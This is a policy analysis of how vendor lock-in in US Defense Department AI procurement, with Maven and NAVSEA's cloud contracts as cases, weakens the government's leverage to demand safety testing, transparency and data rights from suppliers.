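# Vendor lock-in in defense AI procurement and its effect on safety standards

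## How the US military buys AI and sets safety requirements

The US Department of Defense (DOD) buys much of its artificial intelligence from private companies, and for some important systems it relies on a single company. Vendor lock-in occurs when a buyer depends on its current supplier because switching would cost more than it is worth. This raises the question of whether a locked-in buyer can still insist on safety.

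A buyer insists on safety by writing obligations for the supplier into the contract. A testing requirement obliges the supplier to run tests or let the buyer run them. For example, a contract might require the supplier to let government evaluators score its model (the trained AI component that produces outputs) on cases the supplier has never seen. A transparency requirement obliges the supplier to disclose information such as the sources of its training data and the failures it knows about. A guarantee is a promise about how the system will behave. The supplier might promise that its software will find at least nine in ten vehicles in drone video, and the government might withhold payment if the software falls short.

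A company's own limits on how the military may use its model differ from the military's safety requirements because they bind the buyer, and DOD wants to remove them. In the department's January AI strategy (Department of War, 2026; DOD has also used this name since September 2025), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services, which bars suppliers from restricting uses that the law allows. Many people would also call the supplier's limits safety terms, but it is useful to distinguish them from the military's requirements because a military can want extensive testing and no usage limits.

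### What the Maven Smart System is and does

The Maven Smart System (Maven) is a good case because so much of the military now uses it. It grew out of Project Maven, which DOD started in 2017 to bring AI to soldiers. At the time, drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Palantir, a data-integration company, has been the main industry partner since shortly after Google left in 2018.

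The fullest public description of Maven is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Maven pulls in satellite images, drone video, radar, signals intelligence and documents; in 2024 the US command for the Middle East fed it data from 179 sources. Computer-vision models mark possible targets with a yellow box on the user's screen. The user can check the label, select the target and compare the available aircraft and weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user then orders the strike and watches its effects in the same interface. Large language models let analysts ask questions about the data in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

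Use of the Maven Smart System has grown fast. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior official who counted about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun. DOD's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, credited Maven with helping the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, but that figure doesn't show how many of the strikes hit the right targets. The number of older systems Maven has replaced may matter more for dependence. Stanley put it at "six, eight, ten", according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026), and each system DOD retires leaves it with one fewer to fall back on.

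Several companies supply the parts of what users see as one program. The bottom layer is the cloud, the data centers and storage on which everything else runs. In 2022 DOD gave Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub 2026), written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute. The next layer is the platform, the software that connects data, models and users, which Palantir supplies for Maven. Palantir's platform also holds the ontology, the definitions of objects, relationships and permitted actions that it uses to interpret data. For example, the ontology lets the platform treat a shape in a video, a radar return and a line in an intelligence report as referring to the same truck.

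The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes imagery for the military, has handled production of Maven's computer-vision models. Language models reach Maven through a Palantir product called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. Maven used Anthropic's Claude until DOD replaced it in 2026. By September, users had OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok instead, DOD's technology chief Emil Michael told reporters (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

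Sources differ on who owns Maven. An October 2026 Marine Corps message, quoted in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026), describes it as government-owned, contractor-operated commercial software with DOD-owned data and interfaces. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, write that Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. They could both be right if the government owns its installation and data while Palantir owns the code, as the Marine Corps' payment for licenses suggests. An evaluator who wants to inspect the inside of the software needs rights to the code, which owning the data does not provide.

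### One purchase, from requirement to renewal

The Marine Corps bought Maven in stages. In 2024 one of its three expeditionary forces filed an urgent request for an AI-enabled command-and-control platform, and in March 2025 headquarters approved one for the whole service. The Marine Corps (2025) said it chose Maven after the system had become the standard across several combatant commands. In August 2025 it bought a license for unlimited accounts on DOD's secret network, while a field trial with a limited number of users was still running. It expanded the license on October 1, 2026, and a source told Vincent that Marines would now have Maven at the unclassified, secret and top secret levels.

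The 2025 announcement covers accounts and training and, as expected for such a message, mentions no safety terms. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, is more useful for seeing where such terms could go. GAO examined 13 federal AI purchases, including Maven, and compared the problems officials described with guidance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB).

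The buyer can set safety requirements as soon as it writes down what it needs. If nobody states what the system must achieve, testers have nothing to test it against. NGA officials told GAO that DOD had first funded Maven without well-defined requirements, to get it quickly, and that they then could not hold suppliers to their weekly deliverables.

The best opportunity to set safety requirements is at the contract award, since the supplier does not yet have the money. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies to settle data, intellectual property and vendor lock-in in the contract, and encourages them to test products before they sign. Maven officials took a similar approach, giving several companies small contracts to try out their products before committing to larger ones. OMB also wants independent evaluations to use test data that the vendor cannot see and that resemble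 the data in actual use. Requirements left out of the contract can be hard to add later. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, short of time, bought an AI planning tool through an existing contract and then found that it could not require the vendor to do any testing after the award.

Before the system goes live, an official must grant an authorization to operate, accepting the security risk of running it on a government network. The official can attach conditions to the authorization. A secure system can still make errors, such as identifying a school bus as a missile launcher. Hegseth's January strategy lists these authorizations, along with test and evaluation, among the "blockers" that DOD should eliminate. It also sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written in statute, so a testing requirement based only on department policy is fairly easy to remove.

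Once the system is in use, the buyer has to keep checking it, because a model can become less reliable as conditions change and the supplier keeps replacing it. Under the same strategy, a primary criterion for buying models is that the newest ones reach users within 30 days of public release. Testers would have to match that pace to avoid testing versions the military no longer uses.

When a contract comes up for renewal, the buyer can ask for terms the first contract lacked, though its leverage depends on whether it could plausibly switch suppliers. Maven officials told GAO that they wrote increasingly specific AI requirements and clearer data-rights terms into follow-on contracts. This is some evidence that a buyer can tighten terms with its existing suppliers. However, GAO reports only the officials' account and does not show whether the suppliers resisted or what they got in return.

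### The forms a purchase can take

A standard federal contract follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's common purchasing rulebook. The agency states what it needs, evaluates offers, and agrees to a fixed price. If the work is too uncertain to price in advance, the agency reimburses the supplier's costs instead. For large contracts without adequate price competition, a 1962 law requires the supplier to certify its cost and pricing data.

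The FAR has a faster process for buying commercial items, meaning products and services that count as sold on the ordinary market. In the 1990s Congress broadened the definition to include military technology "of a type" that the public or businesses buy. Suppliers of commercial items do not have to give the government certified cost data. Toh and Ayoub found that DOD has used this exemption for Maven licenses, even though few commercial customers need software that handles classified information. The exemption applies to pricing data, not test results, but a buyer who knows less about the supplier's costs is less able to judge what an extra test or disclosure should cost.

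Other transaction agreements (OTAs) cover research, prototypes or follow-on production, and generally fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). In July 2025, DOD used OTAs to award OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI up to $200 million each. The parties have more freedom over the terms than in a FAR contract, so an OTA could include a demanding test program or none. GAO has found that OTAs carry a risk of less accountability and transparency than FAR contracts.

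"Program of record" is a budget status that can apply to any of these, and it means a long-term program with its own line in the defense budget. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered in March 2026 that Maven become one by the end of the fiscal year, although the Marine Corps was already calling it one in September 2025. Steady funding makes it easier to plan years of testing and gives the supplier reason to expect that the customer will stay.

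The military can also choose between buying AI as a product and buying it as a service. With a product, the military receives software and, if its license allows, can keep one version and test it thoroughly. With a service, the vendor provides the capability continuously and may change the underlying system. Most of the contracts that GAO reviewed in depth were for services. GAO thinks this is often the better approach because AI needs constant reassessment, and officials with the most sophisticated systems said that the vendor's support affected results more than the algorithm did. Toh and Mullins object that a military that rents its AI has limited capacity to oversee the models and data behind its decisions. The two positions are compatible if the service contract gives testers access, but without that clause the objection seems right.

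### Who checks

The program office checks a system first and most often. It writes the requirement, manages the contract and hears users' complaints, but it is under pressure to deliver on time. NGA and the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which leads AI work across DOD, shared this role for Maven from 2022 until Feinberg's memo moved oversight of the platform to the CDAO.

The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* explains that section 1533 of that law creates a team to write a DOD-wide framework for assessing AI models. The framework must cover testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with ethical principles, according to the legal publication Lawfare. The CDAO's chief leads the team, which must assess major AI systems by 2028 and dissolves by 2030, according to the AI law database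 AGORA's entry *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025). The office that oversees Maven, and that Hegseth told to field new models within 30 days, therefore also leads the assessment of models, which is an awkward combination even if everyone involved means well.

Section 1513 of the same act directs DOD to develop a security framework for AI and write it into the general rules for defense contractors, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI*. With a general rule, each program office doesn't have to negotiate for these requirements itself. House Armed Services Committee proposals for fiscal 2027 would add both a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and a framework for deploying models rapidly.

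The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is further removed from the program and oversees operational testing of major weapons systems, which checks whether a system works for real users in realistic conditions. Developmental tests, the subject of the Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), happen earlier and inform the design while it is still cheap to change. DOT&E has had its own procedures for AI-enabled and autonomous systems since the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) took effect, but it is short-staffed. Toh and Ayoub report that Hegseth halved its staff and ended its contractor support while it had 268 systems to oversee.

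GAO and the DOD inspector general usually get involved later, as auditors. They can establish what went wrong and recommend changes, but they cannot rewrite a contract. GAO found that DOD had no policy requiring officials to record lessons from AI purchases, such as which testing clauses worked, and DOD agreed to fix this. The Army had awarded Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for an augmented-reality headset. The inspector general's 2022 audit found that officials had not defined basic metrics for whether soldiers would be comfortable using the headset.

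### How large the suppliers are

The newer AI suppliers are growing quickly from a small base. Toh and Ayoub put Palantir's defense revenue at $903 million in fiscal 2025, up from $15 million in 2011. Anduril, which makes drones and other autonomous systems, had $912 million in defense revenue, up from $27 million in 2019. In a typical year between 2016 and 2025, Anduril's defense revenue grew by 143 percent and Palantir's by 54 percent.

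Revenue is a poor guide to how hard a defense supplier is to replace. Lockheed Martin, the largest traditional contractor, took in $76 billion in 2025, and RTX, the second largest, took in $35 billion. Palantir and Anduril together earned about 2.4 percent of Lockheed Martin's total, so by revenue DOD appears to depend little on Silicon Valley. But more than 100,000 people at DOD work on Palantir's platform, and the company earns $903 million a year from the department.

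## Switching costs and the government's bargaining power

### What counts as lock-in

Suppose a rival's software would be worth $5 million a year more to the Army than its current software. The Army should switch if switching costs the equivalent of $2 million a year, but if it costs $12 million a year, the Army is locked in, because switching would cost more than the Army would gain. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) uses "vendor lock" more narrowly, to mean that a program has to keep using the original manufacturer for maintenance because it lacks the technical data, or the rights to the data, that anyone else would need to do the work.

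Lock-in is different from market concentration, though people often confuse the two. A market is concentrated when few companies sell a product. If only two companies sold a certain kind of satellite image, the market would be very concentrated, but an agency that held a competition for each order and thought the two companies equally good could switch with its next order.

A sole-source award is weak evidence of lock-in until one knows the reason for it. An office that needs 50 ordinary laptops by Friday might buy them from one shop without asking for other offers, but many shops sell laptops, so it can buy the next 50 elsewhere. Greenstein (1995), in *Sole-Sourcing versus Competitive Bidding*, studied why federal agencies bought some mainframe computers without competition, and found that the value of the purchase and the amount of competition among vendors both mattered.

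Some buyers stay with a vendor because they like the product. A unit that could replace its translation app in an afternoon might compare a dozen apps every year and keep choosing the same one because it translates best. A buyer is locked in when it stays with a vendor it would leave if switching were free.

An agency can be locked in even when many suppliers compete openly for its contract. Its staff may prefer a rival's product, but the current supplier wins once the agency adds the cost of switching to the rival's bid. The Department of Agriculture may have been in roughly this position. *Avoiding Vendor Lock-In in AI Procurement* (Bright, Emeny and colleagues, 2026) reports that the department paid $112 million more for Microsoft Office than Google Workspace would have cost, to avoid even higher switching costs. That premium is a fair measure of lock-in, provided that the department's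 staff didn't also think Office was better.

### What it costs to leave

The Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which buys and maintains the Navy's ships, has described its own switching costs in unusual detail. In September 2025 it gave Microsoft a three-year sole-source order for cloud computing, according to Washington Technology's *Navy awards Microsoft sole-source cloud contract, admits vendor lock-in risk* (2025). *Justification & Approval for Federal Acquisition Regulation Subpart 16.5 Acquisitions* is NAVSEA's required written explanation of why it did not let other companies compete. Military AI runs on clouds, and leaving an AI platform would involve the same kinds of switching costs.

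Moving data is one switching cost. NAVSEA's system passes data between a network for sensitive unclassified information and a classified one. Other clouds offer similar transfer services, but NAVSEA had verified only Microsoft's for the types and volumes of data involved.

If the command switched to another company, it would also have to rebuild the connections between programs. It had built the whole environment with Microsoft's own tools for running applications, managing databases, storing encryption keys and monitoring activity. Officials wrote that they would have to re-engineer the environment "from the ground up", including applications used for cyber defense.

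Staff also need retraining, and with AI they have to learn more than a new interface. Bright and colleagues point out that users get used to a particular model's quirks and learn roughly how often it makes things up, but can't simply carry that knowledge over to a new model. An analyst who knows that the old model confuses fuel trucks with missile launchers will check for that mistake, but won't yet know which mistakes to check for in its replacement.

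Security officials must approve the new system. NAVSEA's approvals covered the Microsoft environment, and applications running on it inherited many of its security controls. A new cloud would need new approvals, and so would many of the applications running on it.

Finally, switching can interrupt operations. NAVSEA expected a move to take at least 36 months, during which it would pay to run the old cloud while building the new one. Fifteen Navy organizations relied on the system for work including wargames, tracking which ships were ready to deploy, and testing combat systems. An interruption could therefore delay safety testing, which gives the government reason to be cautious about leaving even a supplier that is uncooperative about testing.

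NAVSEA blacked out its estimate of the rebuilding cost, but GAO's *G2 Ops, Inc* (2026), a ruling on a protest against the award, gives it as about $80 million. The NAVSEA officials were trying to justify skipping a competition, so they had a reason to estimate high.

These costs can differ a lot between parts of the same AI system. If a platform can send the same question to several language models, replacing one model may require only some testing, new approvals and a few weeks for users to adjust. Replacing the platform itself means redoing nearly everything NAVSEA listed.

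### From switching costs to safety

The argument that lock-in weakens safety has four steps:

1. Changing suppliers would cost the military a lot.
2. The military's threat to leave is therefore weak, and the supplier knows it.
3. The supplier can therefore refuse a safety requirement, or charge extra for it.
4. The military therefore ends up with weaker safety standards than it would have had if leaving were cheap.

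Economists call the supplier's behavior here hold-up. One side makes an investment that is useful only with a particular partner, and the partner then asks for better terms. Oliver Williamson described how a buyer can start with many bidders but be left with only one once the contract is under way. The buyer loses leverage as this happens.

*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), the standard survey of switching costs, says that lock-in gives vendors lucrative power over their existing customers. But vendors can anticipate this, so they compete for customers in advance with introductory offers and price wars. According to the survey, this early competition can be even fiercer than competition between compatible products. A locked-in buyer may therefore have already received some of the vendor's later profits as an upfront discount.

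Early competition is more reassuring about cost than about safety, because suppliers competing for a contract will offer more of whatever the buyer scores. If the military scores price and speed of delivery, it will get a cheap system quickly, but the competition will not have improved testing.

There is some evidence that suppliers refuse or overcharge, though it comes from equipment maintenance. DOD asked more than 200 programs about the technical data they needed to keep their equipment working. GAO reports that most respondents couldn't overcome the barriers to getting the data or rights to it, and nearly half said the price they were offered was not fair and reasonable. These are the buyers' accounts, and the suppliers might well disagree about what was fair.

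The argument can still fail in several ways. A supplier that could refuse a test might accept it anyway because it is inexpensive or other customers already require it. If the supplier charges for the test and the military pays, the cost rises but the standard doesn't change. The argument also depends on the military wanting the requirement. An official who thinks of testing as a "blocker", the word used in Hegseth's January strategy, won't use leverage to get more of it.

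### A worked example

Some hypothetical numbers illustrate how large switching costs must be before they matter. Yearly figures are in millions of dollars.

Suppose the current supplier's software is worth 100 a year to the military, before subtracting the harm from errors that a test would have caught. The supplier refuses the test, and skipping it has an expected cost of h a year. If skipping it creates a one-in-fifty chance each year of a failure costing 500, h is 10. A rival accepts the test, but its software is worth only 95. Switching to the rival costs 60, or 12 a year over five years.

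If the military leaves, it gets 95 − 12 = 83 a year. If it stays, it gets 100 − h. Leaving pays only if

95 − 12 > 100 − h,

so h must exceed 17. If changing over cost only 10, or 2 a year, h would need to exceed only 7. Tests worth between 7 and 17 a year are therefore the ones lost to the higher switching cost. Even if changing were free, the military would stay whenever h was below 5, because it likes the current software better by that amount. That part is satisfaction with the product and has nothing to do with lock-in.

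| Yearly cost of skipping the test (h) | Value of staying | Value of leaving if switching costs 10 | Value of leaving if switching costs 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 93 | 83 |
| 10 | 90 | 93 | 83 |
| 20 | 80 | 93 | 83 |

The result also depends on the five-year period. If the military expected to replace the new software after two years, the same 60 would come to 30 a year, and h would have to exceed 35. Rapid progress in AI could therefore strengthen lock-in, since the military would have little reason to spend three years moving to software that will soon be obsolete. But it could also weaken lock-in by making rivals' software so much better that switching is worthwhile.

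Even if the military can credibly threaten to leave, the supplier will give in only if complying costs it less than losing the contract. Suppose the contract earns the supplier 20 a year in profit. If the test costs it 3, it should accept. If the test means showing outsiders how the software works, and the supplier expects this to cost it 30 a year in business elsewhere, it should refuse. The military would then buy somewhat worse software from the rival, which would accept the test.

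The military could also pay the supplier to run the test. If h is 10, switching suppliers costs 60 and the test costs the supplier 3, the military cannot credibly threaten to leave, but both sides gain if it pays between 3 and 10 for the test. The most the military would pay is 17 a year when it is badly locked in, and 7 when it is not. So if bargaining went smoothly, lock-in would mostly make safety more expensive, and worthwhile tests would still happen.

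Bargaining may still be difficult because the program office may have no budget for the extra payment. A more serious problem is that the office doesn't know how much the test is worth (h), and by refusing the test, the supplier removes one of the main ways to estimate it. An office that believes h is 5 when it is really 20 won't leave and won't offer more than 5.

### Evidence from federal mainframes

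The best statistical evidence on lock-in in federal purchasing is about mainframes, the large computers that agencies relied on in the 1970s. A program written for one manufacturer's machines usually needed expensive conversion before it would run on another's. In *Lock-in and the costs of switching mainframe computer vendors*, Greenstein (1995) reviewed several agencies' studies of these costs and concluded that the mainframes of the late 1970s had many features of lock-in.

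In an earlier paper, *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages*, Greenstein (1990) tested whether those costs affected who won contracts, using data on more than 550 mainframe purchases that federal offices made between 1972 and 1983. Offices that already had a company's system tended to buy from that company again, but how much they had spent with it made little difference. This is somewhat at odds with the idea that lock-in deepens with every purchase, but it would make sense if most of the cost comes once, when an office sets up an operating system and trains its staff.

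Repeat buying doesn't prove lock-in, because satisfied customers also come back, and Greenstein admits that the data can't fully separate the two explanations. The most useful clue comes from IBM's customers. Offices with IBM's old 1400 series had no good compatible upgrade, so they faced a difficult conversion even if they stayed with IBM. Offices with the newer 360 or 370 series could upgrade without one. IBM kept the offices with newer machines about as often as other manufacturers kept their customers. Offices that had only older IBM machines were about as likely to choose IBM as offices that had never bought an IBM system.

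A desire to avoid conversion costs would explain this pattern better than fondness for IBM would, though IBM's newer machines may simply have suited those offices better. Still, the result suggests that a supplier loses much of its hold on customers when its own new product forces them to convert anyway. Companies replace AI models far more often than IBM replaced mainframes. Each replacement that needs new testing and approval is a chance for the military to try a rival's model too, if its platform allows that. The mainframe data cover who won each contract, and nobody has done a comparable study of the safety terms that locked-in agencies obtained.

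### Committing to leave

For much of the 1970s, the General Services Administration (GSA), which supervised large federal computer purchases, tended to ignore conversion costs when comparing bids. Agencies complained that this forced them into needless and expensive conversions, and around 1980 GSA began to count those costs. *Switching Costs and Bidding Parity in Government Procurement of Computer Systems* (Cabral and Greenstein, 1990) argues that the old policy may have been better than it looked.

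In one model of government procurement, one supplier has lower costs than the other, and each of many offices already uses one of the two. If the General Services Administration (GSA) counts switching costs when it compares bids, a supplier can charge its existing customers more, because a rival has to beat its price by enough to pay for the move. If GSA ignores switching costs, the supplier has to bid lower. Ignoring them works well when most offices already use the lower-cost supplier, because the government gets the low price and few offices have to move. When most use the higher-cost supplier, the government has to pay for so many moves that it would do better to count the costs. Counting only part of the switching cost can also be the best policy. In one example, with half the offices using each supplier, the government did best by counting about a fifth of it.

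When the policy worked, it worked because GSA decided whether to switch suppliers. An office deciding for itself would have stayed with its supplier to avoid the cost of converting, and the supplier would have set its price knowing this.

The same reasoning applies to a safety test. In the earlier case where h is 10 and changing over costs 60, the military gets 83 if it leaves and 90 if it stays, so carrying out a threat to leave would lose it 7 a year. But if the supplier believed the threat and accepted the test at no extra charge, the military would get 100, a gain of 10. Committing to leave if the supplier refuses would be worth the risk when the chance of the supplier giving in is above 7 in 17, or about 41 percent.

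DOD has no obvious equivalent for AI of the 1970s GSA. The Chief Digital and AI Office has two roles, so it would be threatening suppliers on behalf of testers while answering to users. Hegseth's waiver board makes it even harder to commit to those threats, because a supplier that dislikes a test can hope to have it waived unless the test is required by statute.

### Leverage before the award

The Army, for example, could still refuse expensive AI licenses for the XM-30, a planned infantry combat vehicle. It wants AI to help the vehicle's crews find targets. Officials told GAO that they had received proposals with license fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the whole fleet, on top of the cost of the vehicles. The Army rejected the offer and began looking for cheaper kinds of license.

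The Army could refuse the fee fairly easily because it had not yet built a fleet around the software. If the supplier had waited until the full fleet (roughly 1,700 vehicles, based on the figures) was in service and crews were trained on its software, the Army would have had to compare the fee with the cost of refitting and retraining. The dispute was about price, and GAO doesn't mention any disagreement over testing. But when the Army is free to refuse a fee, it can also reject a supplier that won't let evaluators test its software.

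The Army bargained for data rights both early and late on another vehicle, the Stryker, which allows a more direct comparison. When it held a competition to add a medium-caliber gun, it gave higher scores to companies that offered more rights to their technical data, and it got a complete set of data for the gun and its installation. GAO found that the Army had repeatedly tried and failed to obtain unlimited data rights for the base vehicle. In 2024 the Army gave the manufacturer a five-year, sole-source support contract costing about $534 million. Timing probably explains a good part of the difference, although the two purchases differ in other ways, including that a gun requires less documentation than a whole vehicle.

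DOD's intellectual property advisers told GAO that programs have the most leverage early in an acquisition. They still have some later. The Navy bought a full set of technical data for its F/A-18 fighter in its order for the last batch of aircraft, when the manufacturer still had a sale to make. A military that wants a new safety requirement from an existing AI supplier would do well to ask for it just before buying more licenses.

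### Leverage after the award

NAVSEA was in a much weaker position with Microsoft in 2025, even though the Department of the Navy has also announced cloud orders with Amazon, Google and Oracle. NAVSEA asked all four companies in April 2025 whether they could do this job. Amazon, Google and Oracle said they couldn't support the full system as it stood, or couldn't do so in time.

The Microsoft order was worth about $64.6 million, less than the estimated $80 million cost of leaving, so even three years of free service from a rival would not have covered that cost. In the worked example, a moderate safety advantage was enough to make leaving worthwhile, but NAVSEA would have needed a rival with a very large one, at least over the length of this order.

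A small company, G2 Ops, rather than Microsoft, had held the previous contract. It had supported the cloud, which ran on Microsoft's services, since 2021. NAVSEA was able to replace G2 Ops, which then protested to GAO and lost. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft's Cloud Award Violates Research Program, Suit Says* (2026) reports that G2 Ops also sued. During the protest, G2 Ops said Microsoft had refused its repeated requests to renew its license to resell the cloud service. To find where it is locked in, a buyer should therefore look at the suppliers its contractor depends on.

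The order funds a move to a new cloud environment that the government designed and owns. Even so, NAVSEA concluded that only Microsoft could carry out the move without major rebuilding.

NAVSEA did have some protection on price, because it planned to compare Microsoft's offer with its own cost estimate and with the price catalog in DOD's larger contract with all four cloud companies. A testing requirement written into that larger contract would have been protected in the same way. But to add a new testing requirement in late 2025, NAVSEA would have had to ask a company that it had just certified, in writing, as the only one able to do the work. The justification contains no sign that Microsoft refused any test or security demand. The case is good evidence that a threat to leave can become very weak, but it does not show whether any safety standard fell as a result.

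That same September, NAVSEA gave Amazon a sole-source order to move another part of its cloud. NAVSEA estimated that leaving Amazon would cost $75 million and take at least 36 months, and the order was worth about $75.7 million, according to GAO's other *G2 Ops, Inc* decision (2026). Both estimates give the same 36 months, which makes them look rather rough. But if they are even half right, the command had two large suppliers and could not replace either with the other.

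According to Bright and colleagues, Hegseth announced in November 2025 that DOD contractors must keep at least two qualified sources for critical parts of a program, partly to prevent lock-in. Two suppliers give DOD leverage only if each could take over the other's work at a bearable cost. NAVSEA seems to have recognized this problem, since it plans to package future applications in a standard form that runs on any company's cloud.

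### A buyer that can give orders

One could object that the US government has bargaining power even without threatening to switch vendors, because it writes the purchasing rules and is the main buyer of many weapons. During the Second World War, as Toh and Mullins recount, government planners decided how industry would produce weapons, allocated scarce materials, and set prices and wages. Since 1950 the Defense Production Act has let presidents require companies to put defense orders ahead of their other business.

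Being a dominant buyer helps most against a supplier that has few other customers. A shipyard that builds only warships depends on the Navy, but Microsoft, Amazon, or an AI company that sells mainly to businesses and the public could withstand losing the military as a customer. In the worked example, dominance raises only the supplier's loss if the military leaves. This makes the supplier more likely to give in to a threat it believes, but it doesn't make the threat more believable, because leaving would still cost the military 12 a year.

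Switching costs also weaken the government's power to ban a supplier. A ban can hurt the supplier much more than losing one contract would, because the supplier can lose other government customers too, but the military has to stop using the product and bear the full switching cost. DOD used this power in February 2026 when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and military users then struggled to remove the company's models.

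The military can use coercive powers instead of threatening to leave if those powers let it force the supplier to comply while keeping the product. For example, it could order the supplier to hand over existing test results. The law has to cover the demand, and the power to order delivery of goods doesn't obviously include the power to order a supplier to open its software to outside testers. Officials also have to be able to check that the supplier has obeyed, which is much harder when the order is to explain why a model failed than when it is to deliver a file, because officials can't easily tell whether the company's engineers are really trying.

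Congress or DOD could require every supplier to accept the same tests, so that no company can win business by refusing them and no program office has to bargain for them alone. But if the only penalty is losing the contract, a supplier that the military can't replace may still refuse and wait for a waiver. The threat of a fine or withheld payment is more credible, because officials can impose either one while troops continue to use the software.

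## Data rights and the access needed to test an AI system

The Department of Defense can already withhold up to 10 percent of a contract's price from a supplier that delivers faulty technical data, until the supplier corrects them. This power comes from the department's *Class Deviation*, a memo that has set the military's data-rights rules since February 2026. It is useful only if the contract requires the supplier to deliver the data and the government has the right to use them.

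Data rights are the government's legal permissions to use, copy, disclose or modify a contractor's software and technical data, such as drawings and manuals. The contractor normally keeps ownership of these and licenses them to the government. The current rules are interim, and DOD plans to finalize them after public comment, according to *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* (2026), from the law firm Wiley.

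### Who paid, and what the government may do

How much the government may do depends mainly on who paid for development.

| Class of rights | Who paid for development | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | The government | Use it, change it and give it to anyone, for any purpose |
| Government purpose | Both | Anything inside the government; share it outside only for government purposes, such as a competition for the next contract |
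| Limited (technical data) | The supplier | Use it inside the government; share it outside only in a few cases, such as emergency repairs |
| Restricted (software) | The supplier | Run it on one computer at a time, back it up and modify it; let certain contractors fix it or help oversee the program |
| Commercial license | Usually the supplier | Whatever the license allows |

Government purpose rights normally turn into unlimited rights after five years, under the DFARS's *Rights in Other Than Commercial Computer Software* (2025). (The DFARS is DOD's supplement to the FAR.)

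One program can fall into several classes because DOD looks at who funded each part, down to the smallest part it can practicably separate. Suppose a company spends its own money on software that tracks vehicles in drone video, and the Army later pays it to add a module for infrared cameras. The Army would get unlimited rights in the infrared module and restricted rights in everything else, so it could give a rival company the module but not the program it plugs into. Development that a company charges to its overhead also counts as private expense, even though the company's government contracts help pay for that overhead.

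The commercial license matters most for large language models, because software counts as commercial if the company has offered it to the public, even if the military's version has minor modifications. DOD's policy is to accept the same license the public gets. Officials can negotiate for technical information that the supplier doesn't customarily give the public, but they can't require it, except about changes the government paid for. An AI company that keeps its training data secret from the public can therefore keep it secret from the military too, unless the military negotiates access.

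Officials have a little more power over software that isn't commercial. They can't make a company give up extra rights as a condition of winning a contract, but they can count restrictions against the company when they compare offers, as the Army did with the Stryker's gun. They can also challenge a restriction they think is unjustified, but needing the rights is not sufficient grounds, and DOD presumes that commercial products were developed at private expense.

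GAO notes that OTAs also allow freedom in setting intellectual property terms. In its 2025 agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, DOD could therefore have asked for much more than a commercial license provides, or accepted less.

### Owning the data, owning the model, and being able to test

Suppose the Air Force owns a million frames of drone video and lets a company train a model on them. The Air Force still owns the video, but that doesn't make it the owner of the model, which the company may have trained at its own expense.

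A contract that gives the Air Force rights in "software" may not settle whether those rights cover a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its outputs. DOD's definition of software covers source code, algorithms and related material that would let someone reproduce the software, and it excludes databases, but it doesn't mention weights. A buyer could therefore argue that weights are material needed to reproduce the software, while a supplier could argue that they are a database. A sensible contract would name weights explicitly.

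Testing takes both permission and technical means. A license might let the Air Force test a model hosted by the company, but the testers can't do much without an account on the classified network where the military's version runs. Or they might have a working copy on site but a license that forbids them to show it to outside experts. Owning the weights would solve the legal problem, but the Air Force would still need the computing power and expertise to run them.

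### What an independent evaluator needs

DOD's rules already provide for one kind of independent evaluator, the "covered Government support contractor", a company that gives the government impartial advice about a program and has no affiliation with the main supplier or its direct competitors. It can receive restricted software to help oversee the program if it accepts nondisclosure terms. It is not allowed to reverse engineer the software, which could hinder tests that examine a model's internal workings.

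Excluding competitors is reasonable, but it also excludes many of the people who understand the technology best. DOD has not always required this much independence. Toh and Ayoub report that it relied on Scale AI, one of its own language-model vendors, to develop a framework for testing such models.

Data rights provide only some of the six things an evaluator needs. They apply mostly to what the supplier has delivered, so they help less when the military uses a model hosted on computers the supplier controls.

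| What the evaluator needs | What data rights can supply | What needs a separate clause |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed model version | A copy to keep, if the supplier delivers the software | For a hosted model, a promise to keep one version unchanged during the test |
| Query access | Permission to run delivered software, within the license's limits | A test account, enough queries, and the same settings that troops use |
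| Logs | Permission to use any logs the supplier delivers | A duty to record inputs, outputs and version numbers, and to deliver the records |
| Documentation of training data | Permission to use the documents, once delivered | A duty to write and deliver them, which a commercial supplier must agree to |
| Notice of updates | Nothing | A duty to announce changes early enough to test them |
| Freedom to share results | Unlimited rights in test data, if a noncommercial contract made the test part of the work | For commercial software, permission to share results with other agencies and outside experts |

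An evaluator first needs a fixed version of the model to know what the test results describe. If the supplier changes the model halfway through testing, the error rate is an average across two models, one of which has been replaced. Logs matter most after something goes wrong. To find out why the software labeled a bus as a missile launcher, an investigator needs the image, the output and the model version that produced it.

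Evaluators can use documentation of the training data to decide where to look for errors. For example, a model trained only on desert footage should get extra tests in snow. The documentation also helps them check whether the test cases were in the training data, in which case a good score would mean little.

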